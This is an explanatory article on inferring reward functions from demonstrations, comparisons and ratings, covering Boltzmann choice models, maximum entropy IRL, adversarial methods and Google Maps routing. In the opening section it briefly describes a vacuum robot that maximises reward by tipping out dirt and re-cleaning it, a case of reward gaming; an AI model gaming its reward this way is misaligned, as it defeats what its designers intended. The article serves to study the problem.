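# Inferring reward functions from expert demonstrations and from human ratings

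## Rewards, demonstrations, comparisons and ratings

A reward function scores behaviour by giving a number to each state of a task, or to each action in a state, where higher is better. In reinforcement learning, a computer system learns a task by trying to collect as much reward as possible, and the designer usually writes the reward function by hand. Reward inference is the attempt to learn the function from people instead. Learning it from what an expert does is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). It can also be learned from how people judge behaviour they are shown, either by comparing two examples or by grading one.

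Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, defined the IRL problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. This is useful because rewards are hard to write by hand. A vacuum robot that earns a point for each patch of dirt it cleans does best by tipping the dirt out and cleaning it up again. The usual serious example is driving, which Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, described as a task where it may be hard to specify exactly how the different aims trade off. Jordan Alexander, in The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018), asks the reader to decide exactly how much more important pedestrians are than stop signs, a number nobody can give with confidence. But many people can drive, and even more can tell a good ride from a bad one.

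A system could also copy the expert's actions without inferring a reward. Ng and Russell preferred to infer the reward because they thought it was a more compact and transferable description of the task. For example, a record of every turn an expert driver made in one town is useless in the next, but how the driver weighs speed against safety still applies there.

### States, actions and returns

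All of this work models a task as a Markov decision process (MDP). *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chi, Chen and Wei, 2025) lists the parts of an MDP: a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones.

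A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions, such as a route through a garden, or a written answer if each word counts as an action. Its return is the sum of the rewards along it. Later rewards are often discounted, so that a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 two steps ahead adds 0.81 to the return.

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The Q-value of an action in a state is the expected return from taking that action and acting well afterwards. An action can have no immediate reward but a high Q-value. For example, opening a garden gate may give no reward in itself, but it leads to the front door. People choose actions based on something like their Q-values, while reward inference is meant to recover the rewards. The two are linked by planning, which means computing Q-values or a good policy from a known reward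 function. The textbook planning procedure, value iteration, starts with a guess at every Q-value. It then repeatedly replaces each one with the immediate reward plus γ times the best Q-value in the next state, averaged over the possible next states. Chi and colleagues show that each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ. With γ at 0.99, guaranteeing a hundredfold reduction in error takes about 460 rounds for each candidate reward function.

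In reward inference, the reward function in this model is unknown. In *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011) frame IRL as finding out a decision maker's preferences. They treat the workings of the environment as known and infer the preferences with Bayes' rule. The prior is a probability distribution over reward functions that expresses what seemed plausible before any data came in. The likelihood of a reward function is the probability of the observed data if that function were the true one. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood, and rescaling so that the total is 1, gives the posterior, the distribution over reward functions given the data. Some ambiguity usually remains however much data there is. In the extreme case, a reward of zero everywhere makes every behaviour optimal.

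### What people can supply

A demonstration is an expert's trajectory, which the learner treats as evidence of what the expert wants. A comparison, which most papers call a preference, is a judgement that one of two trajectories is better. A rating is a grade or score for one trajectory on its own. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) uses whole numbers from 1 to 10.

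Demonstrating a task takes skill, and few people have the skill to operate some machines. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, give the example of robot arms with many joints, which are hard to steer by hand. They also cite driving research suggesting that people want an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they do. If so, demonstrations of their own driving would misrepresent what they want. Judging behaviour requires only the ability to recognise when it is good, but each judgement provides little information. The answer to a two-way comparison holds at most one bit, and Bıyık and colleagues regard a demonstration as much more informative.

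### The Boltzmann choice model

Combining such different data, or weighing one kind against another, requires a likelihood for each, preferably built on the same assumptions. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) supplied a common form by treating a piece of human feedback as a choice from a set of options, made by someone who tends, but not reliably, to pick the option with the highest reward. Applying the idea to a new kind of data means specifying the set of options and a "grounding" that turns each option into a trajectory, since only trajectories have rewards. For demonstrations and comparisons the grounding is trivial, because the options already are trajectories. It is not trivial when the choice is whether to switch a robot off. Pressing the off button grounds to the trajectory on which the robot halts and stays put, and not pressing it grounds to the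 trajectory that the robot was about to complete.

The probability that the person picks option c, if the reward function is r, is then

P(c | r) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′)),

where r(c) is the return of the trajectory that c stands for and the sum runs over every option c′ in the set. This is the Boltzmann choice model: the probability of choosing an option grows exponentially with its value. The denominator is the normalising sum, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The rationality coefficient β says how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows nearly all the probability moves to the best option. Jeon and colleagues also derive the formula from a maximum-entropy argument, of the kind that underlies the best-known form of IRL.

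*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) still describes the model as the standard account of human choice in RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), and notes that standard approaches treat β as a fixed number. They do so more for convenience than because of evidence that β is constant. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) argue that β should differ between kinds of data, since answering a comparison can be much easier than giving a demonstration. They observe that several earlier papers leave β out, which is equivalent to setting it to 1.

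In a comparison, the set of options is explicit because the person sees two trajectories and picks one. The formula then reduces to σ(β(r₁ − r₂)), where r₁ is the return of the chosen trajectory, r₂ is the return of the other, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the logistic function. The logistic function rises from 0 to 1, and the formula equals one half when the two returns are the same. This is known in statistics as the Bradley–Terry model.

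For a demonstration, the set of options is implicit. Jeon and colleagues assume that the expert chose from every trajectory he or she could have produced, so the normalising sum has to run over all of them. In a random environment, such as a slippery floor, the expert can't select a whole trajectory in advance. Ghosal and colleagues therefore model a demonstration as a sequence of choices of single actions, with a softened form of Q-value in place of the return.

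Ratings are harder to model as Boltzmann choices. Metz and colleagues write a rating as a choice among the possible scores, where every score maps to the same trajectory, the one being rated. Every option then has the same return, so the Boltzmann formula gives each of ten scores a probability of one tenth whatever the reward function is, and the posterior stays equal to the prior. In practice, they treat the score as equal to the return and fit it by squared error, whereas a comparison would supply only an inequality. Jeon and colleagues handle the simpler case of reward and punishment by assuming that a punishment refers to a different trajectory, the one the person expected, which the robot may never see. *MAVRL* (2026), a method for learning from several kinds of feedback at once, simulates comparisons and demonstrations with Boltzmann models but simulates ratings with a separate model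 that has cut-off points between the grades.

### A robot with four routes

A small example shows exactly how demonstrations and comparisons are related. A delivery robot can take four routes, A to D. A route's reward is the sum of w₁ if it delivers the parcel and w₂ if it crosses a flowerbed. The robot does not know these weights, and β is 1. The last two columns show the results for w = (1, −1), the weights of an owner who wants the parcel delivered and the flowerbed left uncrossed.

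| Route | Delivers parcel | Crosses flowerbed | Reward | Reward at w = (1, −1) | Probability at w = (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | w₁ | 1 | 0.53 |
| B | 1 | 1 | w₁ + w₂ | 0 | 0.20 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| D | 0 | 1 | w₂ | −1 | 0.07 |

Suppose the owner demonstrates route A. The normalising sum is e^(w₁) + e^(w₁+w₂) + 1 + e^(w₂), which factors into (1 + e^(w₁))(1 + e^(w₂)). So the likelihood splits in two:

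P(A | w) = e^(w₁) / [(1 + e^(w₁))(1 + e^(w₂))] = σ(w₁) · σ(−w₂).

Suppose the owner answers two comparisons instead of giving a demonstration. Choosing A over C, where the returns differ by w₁, has likelihood σ(w₁). Choosing A over B, where they differ by −w₂, has likelihood σ(−w₂). The product of these equals the likelihood of the demonstration whatever the weights, so the two comparisons provide the same evidence as the one demonstration here. At w = (1, −1), both likelihoods are 0.73 × 0.73, or 0.53.

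Suppose the robot initially considers two weight vectors equally probable, w = (1, −1) for an owner who loves flowers and w = (1, 1) for an owner who enjoys seeing them flattened. The demonstration of A has likelihood 0.53 under the first vector and 0.20 under the second, so the posterior probability of the first is 0.73. The comparison of A with B alone would have given the same posterior. The comparison of A with C would have left the two vectors equally probable, because both owners want the parcel.

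*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026), which works within the framework of Jeon and colleagues, shows that each kind of feedback it covers turns into linear inequalities on the weights as β grows without limit. In this limit, the demonstration of A gives w₁ ≥ 0 (against C), w₂ ≤ 0 (against B) and w₁ ≥ w₂ (against D). The inequality against D follows from the other two, so two comparisons are enough even though A won against three other routes.

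The match is exact only because the routes in this example cover every combination of the two features. Without route D, the sum no longer factors, and the likelihood of A at w = (1, −1) becomes 0.58. In larger tasks, a demonstration still provides information about many comparisons at once, but it isn't equivalent to a fixed number of them. The equivalence also depends on how noisy the person's choices are. When Ghosal and colleagues simulated people at different values of β, demonstrations carried more information than comparisons if the person was reliable, and less if the person was erratic. Someone who picks almost at random from a large set will often choose an option that does little to separate the candidate rewards, whereas the designer of a comparison can leave such options out.

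### When the assumed options are wrong

The calculation treated the demonstration as evidence about the routes that the owner turned down, which is correct only if the owner could have taken them. Suppose the path around the flowerbed is shut that day, leaving only B and D open, and the owner demonstrates B. The correct likelihood is σ(w₁), which does not involve w₂. A robot that assumes all four routes were open will compute σ(w₁) · σ(w₂), and will shift its odds by a factor of e, about 2.7, towards w₂ = 1 and away from w₂ = −1. It now leans towards the conclusion that the owner likes trampling flowers, and nothing in the demonstration would reveal the mistake. This is much less of a problem when the owner compares two routes side by side on a screen, because the available options are known.

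Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) studied errors of this sort in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*. They give the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in a flashy packet without noticing a cheaper, fuller one. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging and high prices. In their experiments on small grid worlds, a simulated person demonstrated the best route from one set of options and the robot interpreted it using another. The median loss was zero for every class of error, so a wrong set often does no harm. Where the robot's set held all the person's options plus a better one that the person lacked (the shut path is a case of this), the mean loss in return was 0.23. Where the robot's set also left out some of the person's options, the mean loss was 2.06, and the worst single loss was 24.7. In the bad cases,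 the person chose the least bad of a few poor routes, and the robot, whose set contained nothing worse, inferred that the person wanted the route's bad features, such as a long path through lava.

It is not settled whether it is better to assume too many options or too few. Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming too many, because the worst mistakes came from sets that left out options the person had. In *I Know What You Meant*, Jonnavittula and Losey (2020) prefer a small set. Their robot starts with the demonstrations themselves as the only options and adds only variations that the person could have produced by small changes to the same inputs. The shut path example supports their approach, since a robot that listed only B and D would have made no error. But a set can also be too small. If it contains a single option, the likelihood is 1 for every reward function and the robot learns nothing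 from the demonstration. Freedman and colleagues drew most of their sets at random, which they admit is unrealistic, so their advice may not apply to people whose limits are systematic. The same problem arises with language models, where the options are all the answers that the writer might have given instead. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) lists complete knowledge of the options among the limiting assumptions of learning from demonstrations.

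## Maximising the likelihood of demonstrations

Demonstrations that are optimal under one reward function are also optimal under many others. Ng and Russell called this degeneracy in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They described the full set of reward functions under which a given policy is optimal, then used a rule of thumb to choose the one that separates the expert's policy most sharply from worse ones. Linear programming makes this choice quick to compute, but there is no particular reason to expect the expert's real reward function to be the one that penalises the alternatives most.

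Abbeel and Ng found a way to match an expert's performance without identifying the expert's reward function. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as whether a car has just hit another one or is in the middle lane. The expected return of a policy is then the same weighted sum of its feature expectations, which are the average discounted totals of each feature along its trajectories. Two policies with equal feature expectations earn equal returns whatever the weights are, so a learner that matches the expert's feature expectations does as well as the expert. Their algorithm alternates between finding the weights on which the expert beats every policy found so far by the largest margin and computing the best policy for those weights. It stops when the margin falls below a chosen tolerance. They proved a limit on the number of rounds, but warn that the algorithm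 may never recover the expert's weights.

Matching feature counts also leaves the behaviour itself ambiguous. Suppose that eight of the owner's ten demonstrations deliver the parcel and two cross the flowerbed, so the average feature counts are 0.8 and 0.2. The delivery robot can match these counts by taking route A eight times in ten and route D twice, in which case it crosses the flowerbed exactly when it fails to deliver. It can also match them by taking A six times in ten and B and C twice each, in which case it crosses the flowerbed only when it delivers.

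### The distribution with the most entropy

*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) resolved the ambiguity by choosing the path distribution with the most entropy among all those that match the expert's feature counts. The entropy of a distribution over paths τ, −Σ P(τ) log P(τ), measures how spread out the distribution is. It is zero if one path is certain and highest if all paths are equally probable. The table shows three distributions that match the owner's counts.

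| Distribution | A | B | C | D | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tramples only when it fails to deliver | 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.72 |
| Tramples only when it delivers | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 1.37 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 1.44 |

In the third row, delivering and trampling are independent, which is reasonable because the counts held no information about a link between them. The principle of maximum entropy dates to the physicist E. T. Jaynes in 1957, and its usual defence is that any other choice adds a preference that the data do not support. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) mentions a second defence, that the maximum-entropy distribution gives the lowest expected log loss if an adversary may pick the true distribution from all those that fit the data. Both defences are arguments for cautious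 prediction, not evidence that people actually spread their choices in this way.

The form of the distribution follows from a short calculation. Let f(τ) be the feature counts of path τ and f̃ the expert's average counts. The task is to maximise the entropy subject to Σ P(τ) f(τ) = f̃ and Σ P(τ) = 1. Attaching a multiplier w to the first constraint and μ to the second, and setting the derivative with respect to each P(τ) to zero, gives

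−log P(τ) − 1 + w · f(τ) + μ = 0, and therefore P(τ | w) = exp(w · f(τ)) / Z(w),

where Z(w) = Σ exp(w · f(τ′)) is the normalising sum over all paths. This is the Boltzmann choice model with β = 1 and w · f(τ) as the return. The multipliers, which came in only to enforce the matching, have become the reward weights.

It remains to find w. Under this model, the average log-likelihood of the demonstrations is L(w) = w · f̃ − log Z(w), and its gradient is

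∇L(w) = f̃ − Σ P(τ | w) f(τ),

or the expert's feature counts minus the counts that the model expects. The gradient is zero exactly when the two match, which was the constraint in the entropy problem. So maximising entropy subject to matching and maximising the likelihood of the demonstrations give the same weights. L is also concave, so a computer that climbs the gradient cannot get stuck on a lower peak.

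Maximum entropy IRL uses the entropy of a distribution over paths, and it returns a single weight vector with no measure of how uncertain that estimate is. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) introduces the method as a search for a distribution over reward functions, but the derivation does not produce one. Bayesian IRL, which a later section covers, computes a posterior over reward functions.

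In the delivery example, Z(w) splits into one factor per feature, so the expected counts are σ(w₁) deliveries and σ(w₂) crossings per trip. Setting them to 0.8 and 0.2 gives w₁ = ln 4, about 1.39, and w₂ = −ln 4. These weights produce the third row of the table.

The estimate depends only on the demonstrations' feature counts. If the owner had taken route A eight times and route D twice, the weights would be the same, and the model would give D a probability of 0.04 even though the owner had chosen it for a fifth of the trips. Correcting this would take a third feature, such as one that equals 1 only on route D.

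A different problem with a single demonstration is that the likelihood can have no maximum. If the owner shows route A once, the counts are 1 and 0, and σ(w₁) never reaches 1 for any finite w₁. The likelihood σ(w₁) · σ(−w₂) therefore keeps growing as w₁ goes to infinity and w₂ to minus infinity. More data do not necessarily help, since ten demonstrations that all deliver the parcel would still send w₁ to infinity. A prior on the weights or, equivalently, a penalty on large ones solves the problem. With a standard normal prior on each weight, the most probable weights after one demonstration of A are about (0.40, −0.40). Ziebart and colleagues point to another penalty, proportional to the absolute size of each weight, which is equivalent to matching the counts only to within a tolerance. A tolerance of 0.1 lets the expected counts stop at 0.9 and 0.1, so the weights are ln 9 and −ln 9, or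 about 2.2 and −2.2. These weights are more than five times as large as those from the normal prior, so with so little data the penalty largely determines how strongly the owner seems to care.

### Computing the gradient

The gradient needs the expected feature counts, which are a sum over every path. A robot that chooses among four directions twenty times in a row has about a trillion paths, too many to list at every update. Ziebart and colleagues avoid listing them with a procedure much like value iteration:

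1. The backward pass starts from the end of the task, where each state gets Z(s) = 1. Working back one step at a time, it computes Z(s, a) = e^(r(s)) Σ P(s′ | s, a) Z(s′) for each action, and Z(s) = Σ Z(s, a) for each state. If transitions are certain, Z(s) is the sum of exp(return) over all paths from s onwards.
2. Dividing gives the probability of each action, P(a | s) = Z(s, a) / Z(s).
3. The forward pass starts from the initial state and pushes probability forward one step at a time, using these action probabilities and the transition probabilities. Adding up the probability of being in each state at each step gives the expected number of visits, D(s).
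4. The update changes the weights to w + α(f̃ − Σ D(s) f(s)), where α is a small step size and f(s) holds the features of state s. The procedure then returns to the backward pass, and stops when the counts match.

The same steps apply to the delivery example if the robot first decides whether to deliver and then whether to cross the flowerbed. Suppose the current weights are (1, −1). The backward pass starts with the second decision, whose total is 1 + e^(−1), or 1.37. The total for both decisions is then (1 + e) × 1.37 = 5.09, the same as the sum over the four routes. The forward pass gives expected counts of 0.73 and 0.27. Subtracting these from the owner's counts of 0.8 and 0.2 gives a gradient of (0.07, −0.07), so the update moves the weights towards 1.39 and −1.39. With ten such yes-or-no decisions there would be 1,024 routes, but each pass would handle only 20 options.

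Each pass visits every combination of state, action and possible next state once per time step, so its running time is proportional to the number of steps times the number of these combinations, instead of growing exponentially with the number of steps. The total computation is still substantial, because both passes must run again after every update of the weights, and separately for each destination if the trips end in different places.

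Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on the roads around Pittsburgh, a network of over 300,000 road segments and 900,000 transitions between them. They collected GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers over twelve weeks. After discarding trips that were too short, too noisy or too full of loops, they trained on about 1,850 trips and tested on 7,403. The reward had 22 features, such as miles of interstate and the number of hard left turns. To save time, they summed over a smaller class of reasonably good routes instead of all routes. Given the start and the destination, the predicted route overlapped with the driver's route for 78.8% of the distance on average, compared with 72.4% for predicting the fastest route and 75.3% for a maximum-margin method, which fits weights that make the expert's route clearly better than any other.

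The next-best method, at 77.3%, applied the Boltzmann model to single actions, using the ordinary Q-value of each action. Early Bayesian IRL used this model too. Ziebart and colleagues illustrate its flaw with three equally good routes between two places, two of which share their first stretch of road. The action-based model splits the probability evenly at the first junction and then splits one half again, so the routes get 50%, 25% and 25%. The path-based model gives each route a third. The path-based model seems to better describe somebody who plans a whole route before setting off. Its advantage is less obvious for somebody who decides at each junction, and the difference between the two models on the taxi data was small.

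### When actions have random results

Transitions on a road map are deterministic, since turning left at a given junction always leads to the same street. When transitions are random, the exact maximum-entropy distribution is generally intractable, so Ziebart and colleagues approximated it by weighting each path by exp(return) times the product of its transition probabilities. They assumed that the randomness has only a limited effect on behaviour.

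Gleave and Toyer give an example in which this fails badly. An agent can take a safe path to a goal with a reward of 1, or try a shortcut that reaches the goal half the time and otherwise ends in a terrible state with a reward of −100. Without discounting, the safe path has weight e, the successful shortcut has weight e/2, and the failed shortcut has a weight of effectively zero. The formula therefore predicts the safe path two thirds of the time, the successful shortcut one third of the time and the failed shortcut never. No agent could behave like this, because the shortcut succeeds and fails equally often. In effect, the formula treats good luck as something the agent can choose, and subtracts only ln 2 from the reward for choosing it. If later rewards are discounted heavily enough, the formula even favours the shortcut.

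The error carries over to the inferred reward. Suppose the expert always takes the safe path to avoid the terrible state. No penalty on that state, however large, brings the predicted share of the shortcut below one third. A learner that uses this formula can therefore fit the demonstrations better only by inferring something false, such as a penalty on the shortcut itself.

Maximising the entropy of the whole path distribution favours actions with uncertain results, because that entropy includes randomness from the environment's transitions as well as from the agent's choices. Ziebart's later work, from 2010, maximises only the part from the agent's choices, called the causal entropy. This is the expected value of −Σ log π(a | s) along the path, where π(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward*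 (2026) explains that "causal" means each action depends only on what has already happened.

Maximising causal entropy subject to the same matching constraint leads to a procedure called soft value iteration:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′),
V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a),
π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)).

In the second line, soft value iteration uses a smoothed maximum where ordinary value iteration uses the largest Q-value. In the 2008 method, after taking logarithms of the backward pass, the value of an action is the reward plus the logarithm of the average of exp V(s′), which the best outcome dominates. Soft value iteration instead averages V(s′) itself. For the shortcut, the 2008 method gives log(½e + ½e^(−100)), or 0.31, compared with 1 for the safe path. Soft value iteration gives ½ × 1 + ½ × (−100), or −49.5, and the probability of taking the shortcut falls to about 10^(−22).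 The two methods agree when transitions are certain, because there is nothing to average. The smoothed maximum also gives the three routes in the earlier example a probability of one third each, because an action that leads to a fork between two equally good routes gains a bonus of ln 2.

*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, notes that maximum causal entropy IRL is nearly the same as a family of models that economists use to estimate preferences from sequences of choices. The rationality coefficient β is easy to add to maximum causal entropy IRL. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) analyses a version with V(s) = (1/β) log Σ exp(βQ(s, a)), in which each demonstrator has a separate β, fixed before fitting.

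The gradient is still the expert's discounted feature counts minus the expected ones, and the algorithm keeps the same form, with soft value iteration as the backward pass. Gleave and Toyer also show that the likelihood view extends to rewards that are not weighted sums of features, such as neural networks. The gradient of the reward function then replaces the feature counts. The maximum-entropy justification no longer holds for these rewards, but they report that the method still seems to work well in practice.

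### Estimating the normalising sum from samples

All of this requires a list of states and known transition probabilities. A robot arm has neither, since its joint angles vary continuously and nobody can predict exactly how an object will slide when the arm pushes it. The normalising sum therefore has to be estimated, and the standard method is importance sampling, which draws paths from another distribution q and averages exp(return)/q(τ) over them. The average is correct in expectation for any q that can produce every path, but its accuracy depends heavily on q.

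The delivery example shows why. At the weights (ln 4, −ln 4), the true sum is 4 + 1 + 1 + 0.25 = 6.25. If q picks each route with probability ¼, the four possible contributions are 16, 4, 4 and 1. Their mean is 6.25, but a sample of two routes could give an estimate as low as 1 or as high as 16. If q is instead proportional to exp(return), it picks A with probability 0.64, and every route contributes 6.25, so a single sample is enough. But this ideal q is the distribution the learner is trying to compute.

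Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, approach the ideal q gradually. They use a policy as q and learn a cost function, where cost is negative reward. Their method alternates between improving the cost function with the samples collected so far and improving the policy with a reinforcement learning step on the current cost. The policy's objective includes an entropy bonus to prevent it from collapsing onto one path. *A Connection between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (2016) points out that if the cost function is correct, the ideal q is also the distribution of the demonstrations, so the procedure ends with both a cost function and a policy that imitates the expert.

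The method can fail when the samples miss the region where the expert acts. Suppose the owner demonstrates route A and the two samples are C and D. Neither delivers the parcel, so w₁ does not appear in the estimated normalising sum. The learner can then raise w₁ without limit, which increases the reward of the demonstration but not the estimated sum. A true log-likelihood can never exceed zero, but this estimate can grow without limit. Finn and colleagues report that their objective often became unbounded when they used small batches. They prevented this by adding the demonstrations to the samples, which puts route A back into the sum. To compute the weights for those extra samples, they had to guess the distribution of the demonstrations, and they used a single Gaussian.

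Finn and colleagues tested the method on a PR2, a two-armed research robot, with 25 to 30 human demonstrations for each task. It placed a plate in a dish rack in every trial, while an earlier sample-based method with a fixed q never succeeded. (A hand-written cost function had made the robot move so aggressively that it cracked a plate.) In a harder task, pouring almonds from one cup into another, the policy learned during training succeeded 84.7% of the time, compared with 10% for the earlier method. But when they kept only the learned cost function and used it to train a new policy for new cup positions, success fell to 34%. They conclude that for complex skills the learned costs tend to explain the demonstrations only locally, and they suggest keeping the policy and discarding the cost. That is sensible if the goal is only to perform the task, but it is a poor result for reward inference.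 Ng and Russell wanted to learn a reward because it should transfer to new situations better than a policy does.

### Adversarial training

In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) asked why anyone who wants a policy should learn a reward at all. They proved that maximum causal entropy IRL with an unrestricted reward function, followed by reinforcement learning on the learned reward, gives a policy that visits each state-action pair exactly as often as the expert does. Matching the expert exactly is too strict when demonstrations are finite, because the expert's recorded frequency is zero for almost every pair in a large environment, and the policy would have to avoid all of those pairs.

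GAIL uses a classifier to smoothly penalise differences between how often the policy and the expert produce each pair of state and action. In each round, the current policy produces some trajectories, and the classifier learns to distinguish the policy's pairs from the expert's. The policy is then adjusted slightly to produce more of the pairs that the classifier attributes to the expert. A generative adversarial network (GAN) works the same way, with one network producing samples and another learning to detect them. GAIL never computes the normalising sum, and the classifier's success measures how far apart the two sets of frequencies are.

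Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, with demonstrations of about 50 steps each. It almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance. On the hardest task, making a human body walk, it matched the expert at every dataset size, while directly copying the expert's actions never got above 60%. Copying did better on one task, Reacher. GAIL needed few demonstrations, but it took about as many trial steps as training the expert from the true reward. It also doesn't produce a reward function. If training succeeds, the two sets of frequencies are identical and the classifier can only output one half everywhere, which provides no information about what the expert wants.

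Adversarial IRL (AIRL), which Fu, Luo and Levine introduced in 2018, changes the classifier so that something remains. Gleave and Toyer give its form as

D(s, a) = exp f(s, a) / (exp f(s, a) + π(a | s)),

where D is the probability that the pair came from the expert, π is the current policy and f is the function to be learned. When the policy matches the expert's, D is again one half everywhere, but now this forces f(s, a) to equal the logarithm of the expert's probability of taking a in s. Under maximum causal entropy that is Q(s, a) − V(s), known as the advantage. So f records how good each action is compared with the alternatives, taking the future into account. Getting from there to the reward requires further assumptions, including transitions without randomness.

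These methods treat learning as a game. *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (2025) formulates it as training the reward function to widen the gap between the expert's return and the policy's, while training the policy to close it. Unlike maximising the concave likelihood of the small problems, updating both sides of this game is not guaranteed to reach a solution. An earlier adversarial method evaluated whole trajectories instead of single state-action pairs, and Gleave and Toyer describe its results as poor.

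Gleave and Toyer also warn about a flaw in common tests of adversarial methods. Many simulated tasks end when the robot falls over, and many programs implicitly give a reward of zero after that point. If the network's design happens to make every reward positive, the robot learns to stay upright as long as possible, whatever the demonstrations showed. In Hopper, a one-legged jumping task, a constant positive reward is enough to produce behaviour that looks competent. Good performance on such a task is therefore weak evidence that the method inferred the right reward. They recommend comparing methods on tasks of fixed length.

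*Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the same alternation between reward and policy to the actions of fraudsters, using sampled feature matching.

### Choosing routes in Google Maps

Road maps are still the best setting for the original method, because the transitions are known and certain. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes and colleagues (2023) applied IRL to a worldwide road network of 200 million states, training on 110 million recorded trips. Their largest reward function had 360 million parameters, nearly all of them adjustments for individual road segments. They split the world into regions and trained a separate reward function for each, which took 1.4 GPU-years in total.

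In this application the reward function is much more useful than a policy, which would have to specify which way to turn at each junction for every possible destination. The reward function needs only one number per road segment and a fixed rule for the destination. The company can compute these numbers once, store them, and answer each request with an ordinary, fast route search.

Applying the maximum-entropy calculation at large scale revealed a weakness. On a road map, the normalising sum includes arbitrarily long routes to the destination. Suppose that every junction offers two ways on. The number of routes then doubles with each step, so the sum stays finite only if the reward for each step is below −ln 2, which makes a route's weight more than halve with each step. Barnes and colleagues saw large spikes in the training loss when rewards came close to zero, and proved that these spikes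 occur when the sum crosses a threshold of this kind. They controlled the problem by carefully choosing starting values, learning rates and stopping rules.

Barnes and colleagues also developed a variant that needs less computation. For the first few steps away from the driver's actual route, it considers all possible routes, as the maximum-entropy method does. Beyond that, it assumes the driver takes the single best route to the destination, which a standard shortest-path algorithm finds quickly. With a limit of ten steps, it trained 70% faster than the full maximum-entropy method and predicted routes slightly better. They suggest that people may plan this way, weighing the options nearby and approximating the rest.

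A predicted route counted as correct only if it matched the driver's route exactly. The baseline took the fastest route, with hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. Barnes and colleagues report that accuracy for driving worldwide rose from the baseline's 42.8% to 49.6%, a relative gain of 15.9%. For mopeds and other two-wheelers, which they could study only in some regions, the gain was 24.1%.

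Most of the improvement came from the size of the reward function and little from the new algorithm. In the nine cities that Barnes and colleagues used for detailed comparisons, the baseline was right 42.7% of the time for driving. Maximum-entropy IRL reached 45.2% with a simple weighted sum of features and 50.1% with the largest reward function. The new variant reached 50.3% with the same reward function. They call that last difference statistically significant, but their threshold was a p-value of 0.122, looser than the customary 0.05.

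Some of the individual adjustments corrected errors in the map instead of describing drivers' preferences. In Nottingham, the map data marked a road as private because it had a gate, although the gate is never closed. Drivers used the road anyway, and the model learned a large positive reward for that segment. This reward helps the model recommend routes, but it misrepresents drivers' preferences, since they presumably don't value that segment for its own sake. The recorded trips are also imperfect evidence of preferences because they came from people who had navigation switched on, some of whom were probably following the app's suggestion rather than choosing for themselves.

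## Fitting a reward to comparisons

Most of the work in fitting a reward to demonstrations goes into the normalising sum, but for a comparison that sum has only two terms. If trajectories 1 and 2 have returns r₁ and r₂, the Bradley–Terry model gives the probability that the person prefers trajectory 1 as

P(1 ≻ 2) = exp(βr₁) / (exp(βr₁) + exp(βr₂)) = σ(β(r₁ − r₂)).

Chess ratings work in the same way, since the difference between two players' Elo points predicts how often one will beat the other.

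To fit a reward function, let μ be 1 if the person preferred trajectory 1 and 0 if they preferred trajectory 2. The likelihood of all the answers is the product of the probabilities that the model gave to each one. Taking the logarithm and changing the sign turns this product into a loss to minimise:

loss = −Σ [μ log P(1 ≻ 2) + (1 − μ) log P(2 ≻ 1)].

This is the cross-entropy loss, commonly used to train classifiers. Here the classifier learns a reward function by predicting which of two trajectories a person will prefer. A tie can count as half a vote for each trajectory, with μ = ½.

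Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features, w · f. For a single comparison, the gradient of the log-likelihood is

β(1 − P)(f₊ − f₋) = β(f₊ − [P f₊ + (1 − P) f₋]),

where f₊ and f₋ are the feature counts of the preferred and the rejected trajectory, and P is the probability that the model gave to the person's actual choice. The right-hand side has the same form as the gradient in maximum entropy IRL, the observed feature counts minus the expected ones. But the expectation now runs over two trajectories instead of all of them, so the learner can compute it without planning and without knowing the transition probabilities. If the reward function is a neural network, the learner only has to add up the network's outputs along each trajectory. Planning is still necessary to turn the finished reward into a policy, but not at every update of the weights.

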